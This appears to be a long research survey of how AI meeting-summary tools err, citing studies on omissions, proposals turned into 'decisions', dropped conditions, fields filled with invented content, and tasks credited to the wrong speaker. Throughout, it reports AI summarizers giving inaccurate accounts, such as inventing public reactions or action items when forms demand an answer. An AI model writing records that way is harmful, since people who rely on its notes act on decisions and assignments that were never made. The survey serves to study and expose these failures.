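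The average of 22 atomic facts per summary covers all six kinds of conversation and is probably too low for meetings, which had 19.5 key facts each, compared with 15.4 overall. If summaries grow in proportion, a meeting summary has about 28 atomic facts, and the chance of at least one error rises to 40%. A much longer summary that Zhou and colleagues print, of a visit to a doctor, splits into 56 atomic facts, which would raise the chance to 64%.

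Assuming that errors are independent, by contrast, overstates the share of summaries that contain one. If the software misunderstands a proposal, every claim about that proposal may be wrong, and some meetings are harder to summarize than others. Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer summaries. They don't change the average, which at 22 facts per summary is 22 × 0.018, or about 0.4 unsupported facts. At most 40% of summaries could therefore be affected, which would happen if none had more than one unsupported fact. If each affected summary had two, the share would be 20%.

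The estimate that one in three 22-fact summaries contains something the meeting doesn't support is toward the high end, and one in five is also believable. At those rates, a team that meets weekly would get roughly ten to seventeen such summaries a year.

### Omission is much more common than fabrication

In a rough comparison using the same data, even the best model, GPT-5, omitted nearly ten key facts for every unsupported fact it added. It missed 19.3% of the key facts, or nearly four per meeting, and added about 0.4 unsupported facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed between seven and eight key facts per meeting and GPT-4o about twelve, while each added about half an unsupported fact. The figures for unsupported facts again assume 22 facts per summary. Omissions are also harder to notice, because they leave no suspicious sentence for a reader to check against the transcript.

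This comparison isn't quite fair, because an unsupported claim is wrong whatever the summary is for, while an omission may be deliberate. Minutes written under Robert's Rules intentionally leave out the debate, so they would score very poorly on completeness.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same checks on the human-written summaries that came with the datasets. For meetings, these contained only 15.1% of the key facts and were 80.8% faithful, worse on both measures than any of the 28 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to very short summaries and the conventions of each dataset, and they argue that such summaries should no longer serve as the standard for models. Some of the apparently unfaithful claims may also have come from agendas and other papers that the writers had and the checking model didn't. The scores don't show that GPT-5 writes better minutes than a competent clerk,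 because nobody asked the human writers to cover a list of twenty key facts.

The prompt matters too. "Summarize the above conversation" doesn't specify that the summary should be minutes or how long it should be. A product with a better prompt might miss less, though a better prompt can't fix errors that come from misinterpreting the discussion.

### The AutoMin competitions

The AutoMin minute-writing competition first ran in 2021. According to *Team Hitachi @ AutoMin 2021* (2021), the main task was to write minutes from a transcript. In two smaller tasks, systems judged whether a set of minutes belonged to a given transcript and whether two sets of minutes described the same meeting. The second competition, in 2023, added sessions of the European Parliament.

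*Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* reports that only one team entered the minuting task in 2025. For comparison, the organizers added the 2023 entries and some minutes they generated with GPT-4. They had no money for human graders, so GPT-4 graded the minutes from 1 to 5 on adequacy (whether they covered the main topics), relevance (whether they stuck to important content), fluency, and grammar.

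GPT-4's own minutes scored 3.67 for adequacy on project meetings and 4.78 on the Parliament sessions. The only team entered four small models trained to avoid hallucinating names. On project meetings, none of these models scored above 1.08 for adequacy, but the best scored 3.50 for grammar, so minutes can evidently read quite well while leaving out nearly everything.

None of AutoMin's four grading criteria is faithfulness, so its grades don't measure how often the minutes were false. The grades are also not very reliable, since GPT-4 tends to give higher grades to minutes written by its own family of models, and its grades matched those of human graders poorly.

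The question-answering task came closer to testing decisions. For one project meeting, the model had to identify which of three demonstration plans the group eventually chose (plan C). GPT-4o averaged 7.74 out of 10 on 130 questions, as graded by GPT-4o itself, but some of those questions were about other details, such as who attended.

### Newer models

The newest of the 28 models Zhou and colleagues studied came out in November 2025. Two studies from 2026 include GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and both suggest the pattern has held.

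Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, describe how Cisco tests the summaries in its Webex meeting software. They compared GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 on 114 meetings. GPT-5.1 kept the most content, scoring 0.886 on completeness and 0.942 on coverage. GPT-4.1-mini, the oldest of the three, had the highest average accuracy, 0.583, but the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant.

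The accuracy of 0.583 isn't directly comparable with the 98% because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues checked each claim against the conversation. Zhong and colleagues checked the summary against a structured list of the meeting's topics, points and decisions, so a true detail missing from the list could probably lower its score. Also, 58 of the 114 "meetings" were White House press briefings, which proved especially hard to summarize accurately and which, like earnings calls, contain no group decisions.

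Zhong and colleagues also report that, over two months, the share of Webex users' ratings that were thumbs-up rose from roughly 69% to 81% for notes and from 78% to 82% for action items. These ratings may not reflect accuracy, because a user can like a summary without having checked it.

Porada and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on their simulated meetings. A language model scored the summaries 4.60 for coherence but only 3.10 for faithfulness, apparently out of 5. When the system also had the organization's slides, emails and voice samples, the scores rose to 4.91 and 3.40.

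These summaries were made from audio rather than a transcript, so speech recognition errors carried over into them. The system built on OpenAI's models recovered 68% of the numbers people mentioned when given one meeting's audio, and 88% with all the extra material. A system built on Google's Gemini 3 models recovered 96% from the audio alone. The difference between the systems could matter more than anything else in the study to a board that has just approved a budget. It may be due as much to the speech recognizer as to the model that writes the summary.

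### What the averages hide

Zhou and colleagues list the 19 key facts for one of their meetings, the first of an AMI remote-control team. Four record which animal each team member drew as a warm-up exercise (a dolphin, an elephant, a tiger and an ant). Two others record that the remote should sell for €25 and cost €12.50 to make. All 19 facts count equally, so omitting the production cost lowers a summary's score as much as omitting one of the animals.

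In real minutes, the consequences of these errors vary widely. An error about small talk may mildly annoy somebody, but if the summary reports a switch of supplier that the team hasn't settled, someone may sign a contract.

One way to fix this is to weight the errors. In their follow-up, *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) rate the severity of each type of error in a summary and then combine the ratings. Omission, hallucination and irrelevance get a weight of 1.1, and repetition, incoherence and bad language get 0.9. The weights differ only slightly, and they depend on the type of error, not its subject. A missing vote and a missing joke are both omissions, so only the severity rating can distinguish them.

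Another way is to score decisions on their own, which few benchmarks do. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It sorts the key facts from 25 city council meetings into decisions, proposals, opinions, reports and factual information, and measures how many of each kind the summaries contained. In English, the language models covered the categories at fairly similar rates. That is a poor result for minutes, which should include nearly all the decisions even at the expense of most of the opinions, though it might be fine for a general summary. The models were from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

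Zhong and colleagues' reference lists also keep decisions in a separate field, so Cisco could presumably calculate a score for decisions alone, but their headline results combine decisions with everything else.

Some recent instructions for LLM judges (language models that score another model's output) single out decisions. The instructions in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), written for city council meetings, count a missing or distorted motion, vote or other formal outcome as a major error. A checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes one question on whether the summary credits everything to the right person and another on whether it presents suggestions or open issues as firm decisions. The supplier draft would fail both. Instructions like these should produce fairer scores, but a board still can't tell from a whole summary's score how many of its decisions the software will misreport.

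Hsueh and Moore's annotators found about four decisions per AMI meeting. If GPT-5 includes decisions at the same 80.7% rate as other key facts, and its errors are independent, the chance that all four appear in the summary is roughly 42% (0.807⁴), so more than half of such summaries would omit at least one decision. GPT-5 may well be better at including decisions than other key facts, and a prompt that asks for decisions should help. But a decision is often spread over several remarks by different people, which makes it harder to report than most facts. None of these studies measured the net effect.

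## How do proposals become decisions and conditions disappear?

The machine's draft of the supplier meeting contains the sentence "The team decided to switch supplier in March." The supplier and month are right, but the sentence reports a decision that the team may not have made and omits Mei's condition that the security review has to clear. Error lists usually put the first fault under hallucination and the second under omission, though both are mistakes about status, meaning whether something people said was a question, a proposal, a conditional agreement or a decision.

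### How the supplier draft gained a decision

The same proposal can appear in a record at five levels of status, from weakest to strongest:

| Status | How a record might put it | What Tom can do about the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Dana asked whether to switch in March. | Nothing yet |
| Suggestion | Dana suggested switching in March. | Gather information |
| Conditional agreement | The team agreed to switch in March if the security review clears. | Prepare it, then wait for the review |
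| Agreement | The team agreed to switch in March. | Prepare it, and sign if no formal approval is needed |
| Adopted decision | The team decided to switch in March. | Sign it |

Agreement and decision differ only where a group has rules about deciding, such as a required vote. In an informal team, they may be the same thing.

The supplier conversation supports conditional agreement at most, and Dana's closing remark about price might mean there was even less. Two small edits separate a conditional agreement from the machine's draft. Deleting "if the security review clears" removes the condition, and changing "agreed" to "decided" makes the agreement an adopted decision. Neither edit adds a name, number or date, so nothing looks out of place.

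Nobody replied to Mei, so the transcript doesn't show whether the team accepted her condition or whether it applied only to her own support. The draft is wrong either way, because the agreement is conditional if the team accepted her condition, and Mei hasn't agreed if it didn't.

Researchers have listed errors like these for years. *CONFIT* (2021) has a category for summaries that get words like "may", "should" and "could" wrong, and *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) has one for wrong conclusions drawn from contradictory or unconfirmed events. Ramnath and colleagues also found that 20.8% of their 192 summaries presented something a speaker said as a fact, for example by reporting that the assistant began looking up a recipe when it had only said it was doing so. In minutes, the equivalent would be reporting that Tom is sorting out the contract when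 he had only offered to.

Products already in use make such errors too. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. In one test consultation, the doctor discussed a choice between two antibiotics, but the note listed both as prescribed. In another, the only mention of aspirin's risks was a question about whether a previous clinician had discussed them, but the note recorded that the patient had been counselled about them.

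### Rewriting tends to make claims more certain

The most direct evidence on certainty inflation comes from two 2026 studies, neither of which used meetings. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models first paraphrased each sentence. In a second task, they rewrote the scientific findings for The New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

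Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite and judged which expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. Belem and colleagues checked these judgments against those of 129 people. The people agreed only weakly with one another, but the model's ratings correlated better with their average view than a typical individual's did (0.47, compared with 0.34).

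The table shows the percentage of rewrites that were more or less certain than the original:

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

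Most models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The main exception was Llama, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific sentences and lowered it more often in the X-ray sentences. The bias was clearest when the original sentence was tentative. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences.

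Many of these shifts are slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still produced more upward shifts than downward ones. These lower rates are probably a better guide for minutes, because changing "if the review clears" to "decided" is a large shift.

Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano.

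Belem and colleagues also had the models paraphrase or summarize 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to writing minutes. Depending on the model, 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions changed in certainty, and claims became more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they became less certain. For whole X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed. The method for comparing whole documents was checked less against human judgment than the one for single sentences.

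Finally, they had each model rewrite its own output five times in a row. With science, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but with the X-ray sentences it kept building up. The share that Claude Haiku had made more certain than the original rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs), became "may be present", and ended as "are present". A meeting recap could lose its hedges in the same way if a manager has software condense it for a weekly report and someone else has software turn that report into a project plan.

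### Asking a model to keep the uncertainty

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, used rule-based software to extract 9,184 pairs from 1,200 clinical documents. Each pair contains a medical target and the cue that shows how sure the writer was. In "possible pneumonia", the target is "pneumonia" and the cue is "possible". They sorted the cues into five levels: absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. The last level is much like a question at a meeting, because the writer has asserted nothing.

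Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) summarized the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care, once with a plain instruction and once with an added instruction to preserve uncertain statements and not make them definite. The table gives the range across the models. The first measure is a percentage of all pairs in the source, and the others are percentages of the pairs whose target appeared in the summary.

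| Measure | What it counts | Plain instruction | Told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retained | The target appears in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Uncertainty retained | The target has the same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
| Certainty assertion | The cue is gone and the target is stated as definite | 38–42% | 24–29% |
| Partial certainty | The wording moves toward certainty but stays short of definite | 5–6% | 4–5% |
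| Over-hedging | The wording becomes less certain | About 2% | About 2% |

Multiplying the measures gives the outcomes for every 100 pairs in the source. Gemini's plain summaries left out about 50, kept 23 at the right level and stated 19 as definite. With the added instruction, they left out 38, kept 39 at the right level and stated 15 as definite. That is a big improvement for one extra instruction, but the summaries still kept fewer than half of the pairs at the right level.

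About 35% of the pairs are plain negations such as "no evidence of", so not every lost cue was a hedge. The extraction software also made mistakes (reviewers judged 82% of the pairs they checked to be correct), so the percentages are rough.

Belem and colleagues tried a similar instruction on the scientific sentences. They told the models to preserve the meaning and the degree of certainty, and not to hallucinate. This cut the share of paraphrases that changed the degree of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites that did so from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. An organization that adds such an instruction to its notetaker's prompt might therefore remove most of the bias toward making statements firmer, but still get many individual statements wrong.

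The models can often recognize a hedge even though they drop it when writing. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini what level of certainty a short passage expressed about the target, the model chose the right level 78.4% of the time. It did best on clear negations and worst on "possible". It may therefore help to have the software assign each item a status in a separate step before it writes any prose. *Speak for Me* (2026), which prepares a language model to take part in a meeting as somebody's delegate, similarly requires questions, proposals and decisions to go in separate bullets.

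### What the medical results mean for meetings

Both studies asked software to restate what somebody else had said, and a handoff summary does much the same job as a recap. Although the studies used different texts and measures, both found that most errors overstated the certainty of the original. AI-generated meeting minutes probably err in the same direction.

The rates may be different for meetings. In "possible pneumonia" the hedge is right next to the claim, but in a meeting, the proposal may come from one person and the condition from another. A model can lose Mei's condition by skipping her line, without rewording anything Dana said, so conditions are probably easier to lose than a doctor's hedges. On the other hand, doctors choose their hedges carefully, while people in meetings say "I think" and "kind of" out of politeness, so a model that drops many spoken hedges may do little harm.

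Both studies also mainly measured expressions of doubt, whereas Mei was setting a condition. Neither reported separately how often models drop an "only if", and nobody seems to have tested this on meetings. The closest evidence is the clinicians' feedback analyzed in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025). Users repeatedly asked for clearer instructions on adjusting doses, including the "conditions for changes", and reported that notes left out patients' decisions about surgery. This feedback suggests that scribes do lose conditions, but not how often or why.

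### Does shortening remove the qualifiers?

Summaries may lose conditions and overstate certainty partly because they have to be short and qualifying clauses are easy to cut. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty, even after the researchers controlled for the model and for how closely the rewrite matched the original's meaning. But among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of the news versions.

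Du and colleagues' results also suggest that shortening is not the whole explanation. Their models separately rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. This task puts less pressure on the models to be brief than summarizing does, yet they preserved the level of certainty less often, in 34% to 39% of the retained pairs under the plain instruction.

Style may explain some of the rest. Models writing as journalists used phrases like "Scientists have discovered", which make it hard to include a hedge such as "may". Human journalists do this too, but their news versions of the same findings changed certainty only 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is loose because the journalists had different information and aims. Minutes also have stock phrases, such as "the team agreed", and a model that has learned them might use them even when the team did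 not agree.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models tend to strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. Random variation in the output doesn't explain the shifts either, since the shifts became more common when the researchers turned that variation off.

In any case, space is a poor excuse in the supplier draft. "If the security review clears" is five words long.

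### Headings that ask for a decision

A summary template with a "Decisions" heading may lead the model to find something to put there. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested the general idea by asking 13 models unanswerable questions and changing only the response format. In one test, the models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post. They saw the post, its 12,400 likes and the number of replies, but none of the replies.

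GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in ordinary prose. It invented one in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the public's sentiment, and in none when the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. But that option helped only some models. The nine models with downloadable weights still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials. In a smaller test with the field required, explicitly telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of six.

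The type of field also affected whether the model made up an answer. When nobody had transcribed the phone call for a customer support ticket, GPT-5.5 always picked a mood for the customer from the fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. When the ticket included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so forms seem to cause errors mainly when the true answer is missing or doesn't fit.

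This is good experimental evidence that forms can lead to invented entries, but Usman didn't test meetings. A "Decisions" heading over free text is presumably safer than a required field, because the software can write "None" or leave the heading out. A fixed list of statuses looks riskier. None of the four statuses Google Meet attaches to items under Decisions means "agreed on a condition". "Aligned" would hide Mei's condition unless the item's text included it, and "Needs further discussion" would hide how much the team had agreed on.

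Some research prompts ask for more than a heading. The outline in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) has a section for key decisions and asks for the decision-maker, rationale and anticipated impact of each. Nobody at the supplier meeting gave a rationale for switching, so a model following that outline would have to leave the rationale blank or invent one. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025), which generates artificial meetings for research, includes a prompt that asks for each topic to conclude "with clear outcomes", though many real discussions end without them.

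An older experiment, *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), tested something similar on meetings. Five models summarized particular topics from city council meetings, and professional annotators checked every sentence. On average, 14.4% of the sentences contained an error when the topic was central to the discussion, and 27.8% when the meeting had barely touched on it. For GPT-3.5, the best of the five, the error rates were 4.4% and 9.4%, and it sometimes replied that the meeting hadn't covered the topic. These models are long outdated, but the result fits with Usman's finding that models make more things up when asked for something the source barely covers.

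### Decisions that change later in the meeting

A model might also report a decision correctly but miss that the group changed it later in the meeting. The evidence for this is indirect and conflicting.

*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai et al., 2026) used generated workplace group chats, in which participants sometimes reversed an earlier decision, to test systems that are supposed to remember long conversations. The best system answered only 27.1% of the questions about changed decisions correctly. But the benchmark kept only questions that a simpler system had failed, so low scores were to be expected. The chats also averaged 2.7 million tokens, about 270 times the length of the meetings in OmniCSEval, so the systems had to search for the relevant messages, whereas a model summarizing a one-hour meeting can read the whole transcript.

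*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that a model can acknowledge a later clarification and still answer based on the interpretation it should have dropped, a failure that a full transcript wouldn't prevent. *Found in Conversation* (2026), however, tested models on short math conversations in which the user gave wrong numbers and later corrected them. Accuracy barely changed, at 69.5% with the corrections and 71.0% without them.

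Both are probably right about different cases. An explicit correction like "Sorry, I meant 40" is easy to follow. But when someone says "OK, let's come back to price next week", they don't retract anything, and a model has to work out that the remark might reopen the choice of supplier. No experiment appears to have measured how often summaries of single meetings miss either kind of reversal.

Notes written during a meeting have an extra problem because the software drafts them before people have made their later remarks. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) simulated this by having a model summarize the first half of a dialogue, then repairing the summary using the full dialogue. The researchers deliberately chose dialogues in which the second half mattered, so we can infer little from the experiment about how common the problem is. Live notetaking software should still recheck its earlier entries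 when the meeting ends.

### When minutes should leave hesitation out

Good minutes should arguably sound firmer than the meeting did. Under Robert's Rules, they omit the debate. A discussion full of "maybe" and "I suppose so" can end in a clear decision, and a secretary who recorded every doubt would make a settled matter look open. By this standard, some of what researchers count as certainty inflation is competent editing.

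This is right about hesitation that the group resolved. If Luis had said he wasn't convinced on price, and Dana had then shown him a quotation that satisfied him, the minutes wouldn't need to mention his doubt.

It doesn't extend to conditions. Du and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where phrases like "possible pneumonia" are "not simply cautious wording", because they affect whether a doctor orders more tests or starts treatment. A useful test for minutes is whether leaving the words out would change what somebody may do after the meeting. If the minutes omit Mei's condition, Tom could sign a contract with a supplier that then fails the security review. Formal procedure protects conditions better than informal meetings do, because a condition the members adopt becomes part of the motion, and even the briefest minutes record the motion.

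Luis's doubt about price is harder to classify. The team neither resolved it nor made it a condition, but Dana put price on next week's agenda. The minutes can leave out how Luis felt (whether they should record his dissent is a separate question), but they need to show that price is still undecided.

A better draft might read: "The team is prepared to switch to the new supplier in March if the security review clears. It will discuss price next week." This leaves out all the hesitation and avoids the word "decided", which the conversation doesn't clearly support. If someone had announced later in the meeting that the review had cleared, the draft could have left out the condition too.

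## Are statements and tasks credited to the right people?

The second sentence of the supplier draft, "Dana will handle the contract," names the wrong person. Tom said "I can sort the contract." If nobody catches this, Dana may leave the contract to Tom because she heard him offer, while Tom may read the draft and assume Dana has taken it over. In that case, nobody writes to the supplier.

The draft doesn't show where the mistake came from. Perhaps Tom and Dana spoke at once, or the software mistook their voices for one person's. It may have told the voices apart but put the wrong name on Tom's. Or the transcript may have been correct, but the language model that summarized it took "I" to mean the chair.

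### When people talk at once

In the office meetings that Cornell and colleagues used to compare transcription systems, at least two people were talking at once about 30% of the time, compared with 14% in one-to-one interviews. Some of this overlap is only "mm-hmm" and "yeah", but a "yeah" matters if the speaker is accepting a task.

Most transcripts can't show overlapping speech because they assign each word to a single speaker. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested five commercial transcription services on office meetings. The output of four showed almost no overlapping speech, though the services may detect it internally. If Tom starts his offer before Dana has finished saying "from March", his words can easily be transcribed as part of her turn.

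*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes an exchange from a real AMI meeting. One person offered, "I can explain it." A second said "Yeah", a third asked the first about some code, and the first answered. Google's speech recognizer ran all four turns together, and the software credited them to the second person. When the researchers added a step that splits such passages by voice, the software credited the offer to the third person, again wrongly. It credited the right person only after a simulated participant objected.

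Across the AMI test meetings, the splitting step and such objections together cut the amount of speech credited to the wrong speaker by about 53%. However, a language model with access to the true transcript played the participants. Real people would have to notice the errors while taking part in the meeting.

### Several people on one account

Suppose Dana, Tom and Mei sit in a conference room while Luis phones in. Unless the software recognizes voices, the notes can at best credit Tom's offer to the room, as Microsoft says its own notes do. If the three had gathered around Dana's laptop, the platform might well have labeled everything they said as Dana's, and the notes would have recorded the supplier draft just as they did.

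Few studies have looked at how often this happens. Porada and colleagues included such calls in OSynth, with some people around a shared microphone and others joining remotely over simulated phone-quality audio, but their main results don't separate these calls from other meetings.

### Splitting one person and merging two

When several people share a microphone, the software has to sort the recording by voice. It can split one person into two, so that Tom appears as both "Speaker 2" and "Speaker 5", or merge two people, so that Tom and Dana are both "Speaker 1". Merging is probably worse for tasks, because it can assign Tom's task to Dana, while a split may assign it to an unfamiliar label that somebody will query.

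Vispute and colleagues measured splitting on 129 short office meetings, with participants drawn from the same 12 people. Each service received audio from one distant microphone per meeting. The researchers passed its output to a shared voice-matching service, which was supposed to give each person the same identity in every meeting. The 12 people became 14 identities with AssemblyAI's output, 14 to 16 with ElevenLabs', 26 with Deepgram's, 71 with OpenAI's and 75 with PyannoteAI's. With background noise added, OpenAI's count rose to 124.

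A count close to 12 doesn't prove that the labels are right, because a system can split one person's speech between labels and put other people's speech under the same one. OpenAI's service did both. Its count was off by an average of 1.4 people in meetings that typically had four or five, and roughly 16% of the speech under its labels came from somebody other than the label's main speaker. The researchers work at Foyer, whose own system had the best average score across meetings in the comparison, so their ranking needs some caution. The counts still show how differently services can handle the same recordings.

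Some of these errors carry over into later meetings. In a test on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues let their system build voice samples from passages where people talked over each other. Within each meeting, the error rate hardly changed (42.9%, compared with 42.5% for samples without overlap). But when each person had to keep one identity across all the meetings, it rose from 41.4% to 67.8%. A notetaker that learns Tom's voice from a moment when Dana was also talking may keep confusing the two in later meetings.

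Adjusting the software may not solve this. Cornell and colleagues found that settings which improved the speaker count for two-hour dinner parties tended to worsen it for six-minute office meetings, and vice versa.

### Bevan, Devin and Devon Ashby

Even perfect diarization identifies speakers only by number, so the software still has to find their names. Porada and colleagues' OSynth is the most direct test of whether tasks are credited to the right people.

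With real meetings, researchers have to reconstruct afterward who agreed to do what. Porada and colleagues avoided this by having a language model invent the organizations. The model wrote each organization's staff list, projects, decisions and outstanding tasks, then generated meetings, emails, documents and slides to match. Other software turned the meeting scripts into speech, with a different cloned voice for each employee, and added the acoustics of a room or a call. The full collection has 160 organizations and 570 hours of audio. The researchers know who owns every task, so they can check each name against a true record.

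They tested two systems on 238 meetings from 15 of the organizations. One used OpenAI's models, with GPT-5.5 writing the notes, and the other used Google's Gemini 3 models. Each system processed every meeting three times:

- with only the audio;
- with the audio and its own notes from earlier meetings;
- with all of that plus voice samples, a list of names, slides and emails.

The table shows three of the results as percentages. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Assignee accuracy is how often a task in the notes had the right owner. Speaker consistency is how often the same person got the same name from one meeting to the next.

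| System | Information | Word error rate | Assignee accuracy | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Audio only | 16.2 | 48.5 | 22.0 |
| OpenAI | Plus its earlier notes | 15.5 | 50.4 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI | Plus voices and documents | 14.4 | 69.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini | Audio only | 9.9 | 6.9 | 26.5 |
| Gemini | Plus its earlier notes | 9.9 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemini | Plus voices and documents | 9.5 | 63.0 | 34.9 |

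With audio alone, OpenAI's system scored seven times as high as Gemini's, but the researchers scored assignees by different rules for the two systems. OpenAI's system got partial credit for matching part of a name, such as "Devon" for "Devon Ashby", while Gemini's had to match the name exactly. Colleagues rarely use each other's surnames in meetings, so a system given only the audio will often fail an exact match even when it has identified the right person. Some of Gemini's jump from 7% to 63% may therefore come from the surnames in the staff list. The same could be true of a smaller part of OpenAI's gain, since a full name presumably earned more credit than a partial one.

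The individual errors are easier to interpret. OpenAI's system called Devon Ashby, an engineer, first "Bevan" and then "Devin". In a meeting with his manager, he had agreed to document what happens to a payment if the company's software switches providers while retrying it. As the system got more information, its notes assigned this task to each of the three names in turn, although all three versions described the task reasonably well. The system had transcribed a name wrongly and had nothing to check it against. The problem wasn't telling many similar voices apart, since only two people were in the meeting. Two days later, with audio alone, the system called him "Devin", so a search for Bevan's tasks would have missed any he took on in that second meeting.

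In another meeting, an employee called Darren was to deliver a design by Friday, but the notes made from the audio listed the task under "Ryan", who wasn't at the meeting. The prompt had told the model to write "Unassigned" if nobody mentioned the speaker's name.

Porada and colleagues also tested which of the extra materials helped. On a subset of 50 meetings, OpenAI's system scored 52.4% with its earlier notes, 69.8% with voice samples added, 75.2% with the documents and staff list added instead, and 79.2% with both added. It's a little surprising that text helped more than voices, but a staff list makes "Bevan" an unlikely answer, and emails about a project may show who is working on it.

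The extra information reduces errors, but it may also make the remaining ones harder to notice. Readers can easily spot "Bevan" as an error if their organization employs no Bevan. Systems with voice samples, however, were prompted to choose exactly one name from the people who had provided a sample. A wrong answer would therefore name a real colleague, as in "Dana will handle the contract" when someone else had agreed to do it. A visitor without a sample would presumably be identified as a member of staff.

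OSynth's percentages may not carry over to real meetings. People who read pairs of excerpts picked out the invented one only 56% of the time, not much better than chance, but the audio is less natural than the text. It has about a third as many noticeable pauses per minute as the recordings from which the researchers cloned the voices. The researchers also tried the Gemini system on eight real AMI meetings, where extra context slightly improved the summaries, but they didn't score assignees. They work for Otter.ai, which sells a notetaker, so they have an interest in finding that such software works better with access to a company's emails and documents. The finding may still be right, since a staff list should help with names.

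### "I can do that"

The summarizer can also introduce the error itself. Tom's offer in the supplier meeting mentions the contract, but people often just say "I can do that". The model then has to work out who "I" is and what "that" refers to, perhaps from a question several turns earlier. Identifying the speaker should be easy if the transcript names each one, but models still get it wrong.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for such failures in three OpenAI models. They gave the models existing transcripts of 20 design, academic and parliamentary meetings, so neither a microphone nor diarization could be at fault. Other software wrote questions that a participant might naturally ask, and steered toward the kinds that had already caused trouble. A language model scored the answers. (As a check, the researchers planted 95 speaker swaps in correct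 answers, and it caught 93.)

Of the 1,049 faulty answers, 16.0% credited something to the wrong person. Another 10.4% invented an action item or made one too specific, for example by naming an owner for a task the group had only discussed in general terms. The table's figures are rough percentages of all of each model's answers, calculated by multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of its failures in each category.

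| Model | Faulty answers | Wrong speaker | Invented or over-specific task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The strongest model credited the wrong speaker about a fifth as often as the weakest, but it was no better than GPT-4.1 at avoiding unsupported tasks. This may be because finding who said a line takes careful reading, while deciding whether anyone took on a task means judging what people meant. A helpful assistant may also be too ready to name an owner. The questions were deliberately difficult and differed between models, so the figures don't show how often ordinary minutes contain these errors, but they do show that models can make them even when the transcript is correct.

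### How much do bad speaker labels hurt a summary?

Cornell and colleagues found that poor transcripts can lead to good summaries. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that mislabeled speakers don't matter much either.

They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of about 200 words from each system's transcripts, with instructions to make clear who said what, who proposed ideas and who took on tasks. They scored the summaries in several ways, including with GPT-4o as a judge. They also deliberately damaged some transcripts. Randomly deleting half the words clearly lowered the summaries' scores, whether or not the speaker labels were also wrong. They report no such drop when they kept every word but assigned each utterance to a random speaker.

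It's more likely that the scores barely reflected the attribution errors than that the summarizer repaired the labels. Cornell and colleagues think that language models can compensate for some errors in both words and speakers, which is plausible in ordinary cases. If a transcript has Dana asking a question and then answering "Sounds good, I can sort the contract", a good model might infer that somebody else had spoken. But when every label is random and the speakers are only numbers, the model has almost nothing to work with, so many of those summaries must have credited people with things they hadn't said.

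The experiment also didn't test names. Before summarizing, the researchers matched each system's numbered speakers to the real ones as well as they could, which a notetaker can't do. They also found that without the instruction to say who said what, the summaries were so generic that transcript errors made no appreciable difference. A summary like "the team discussed the contract" contains no attribution errors, but Tom can't learn from it that he has a task to do.

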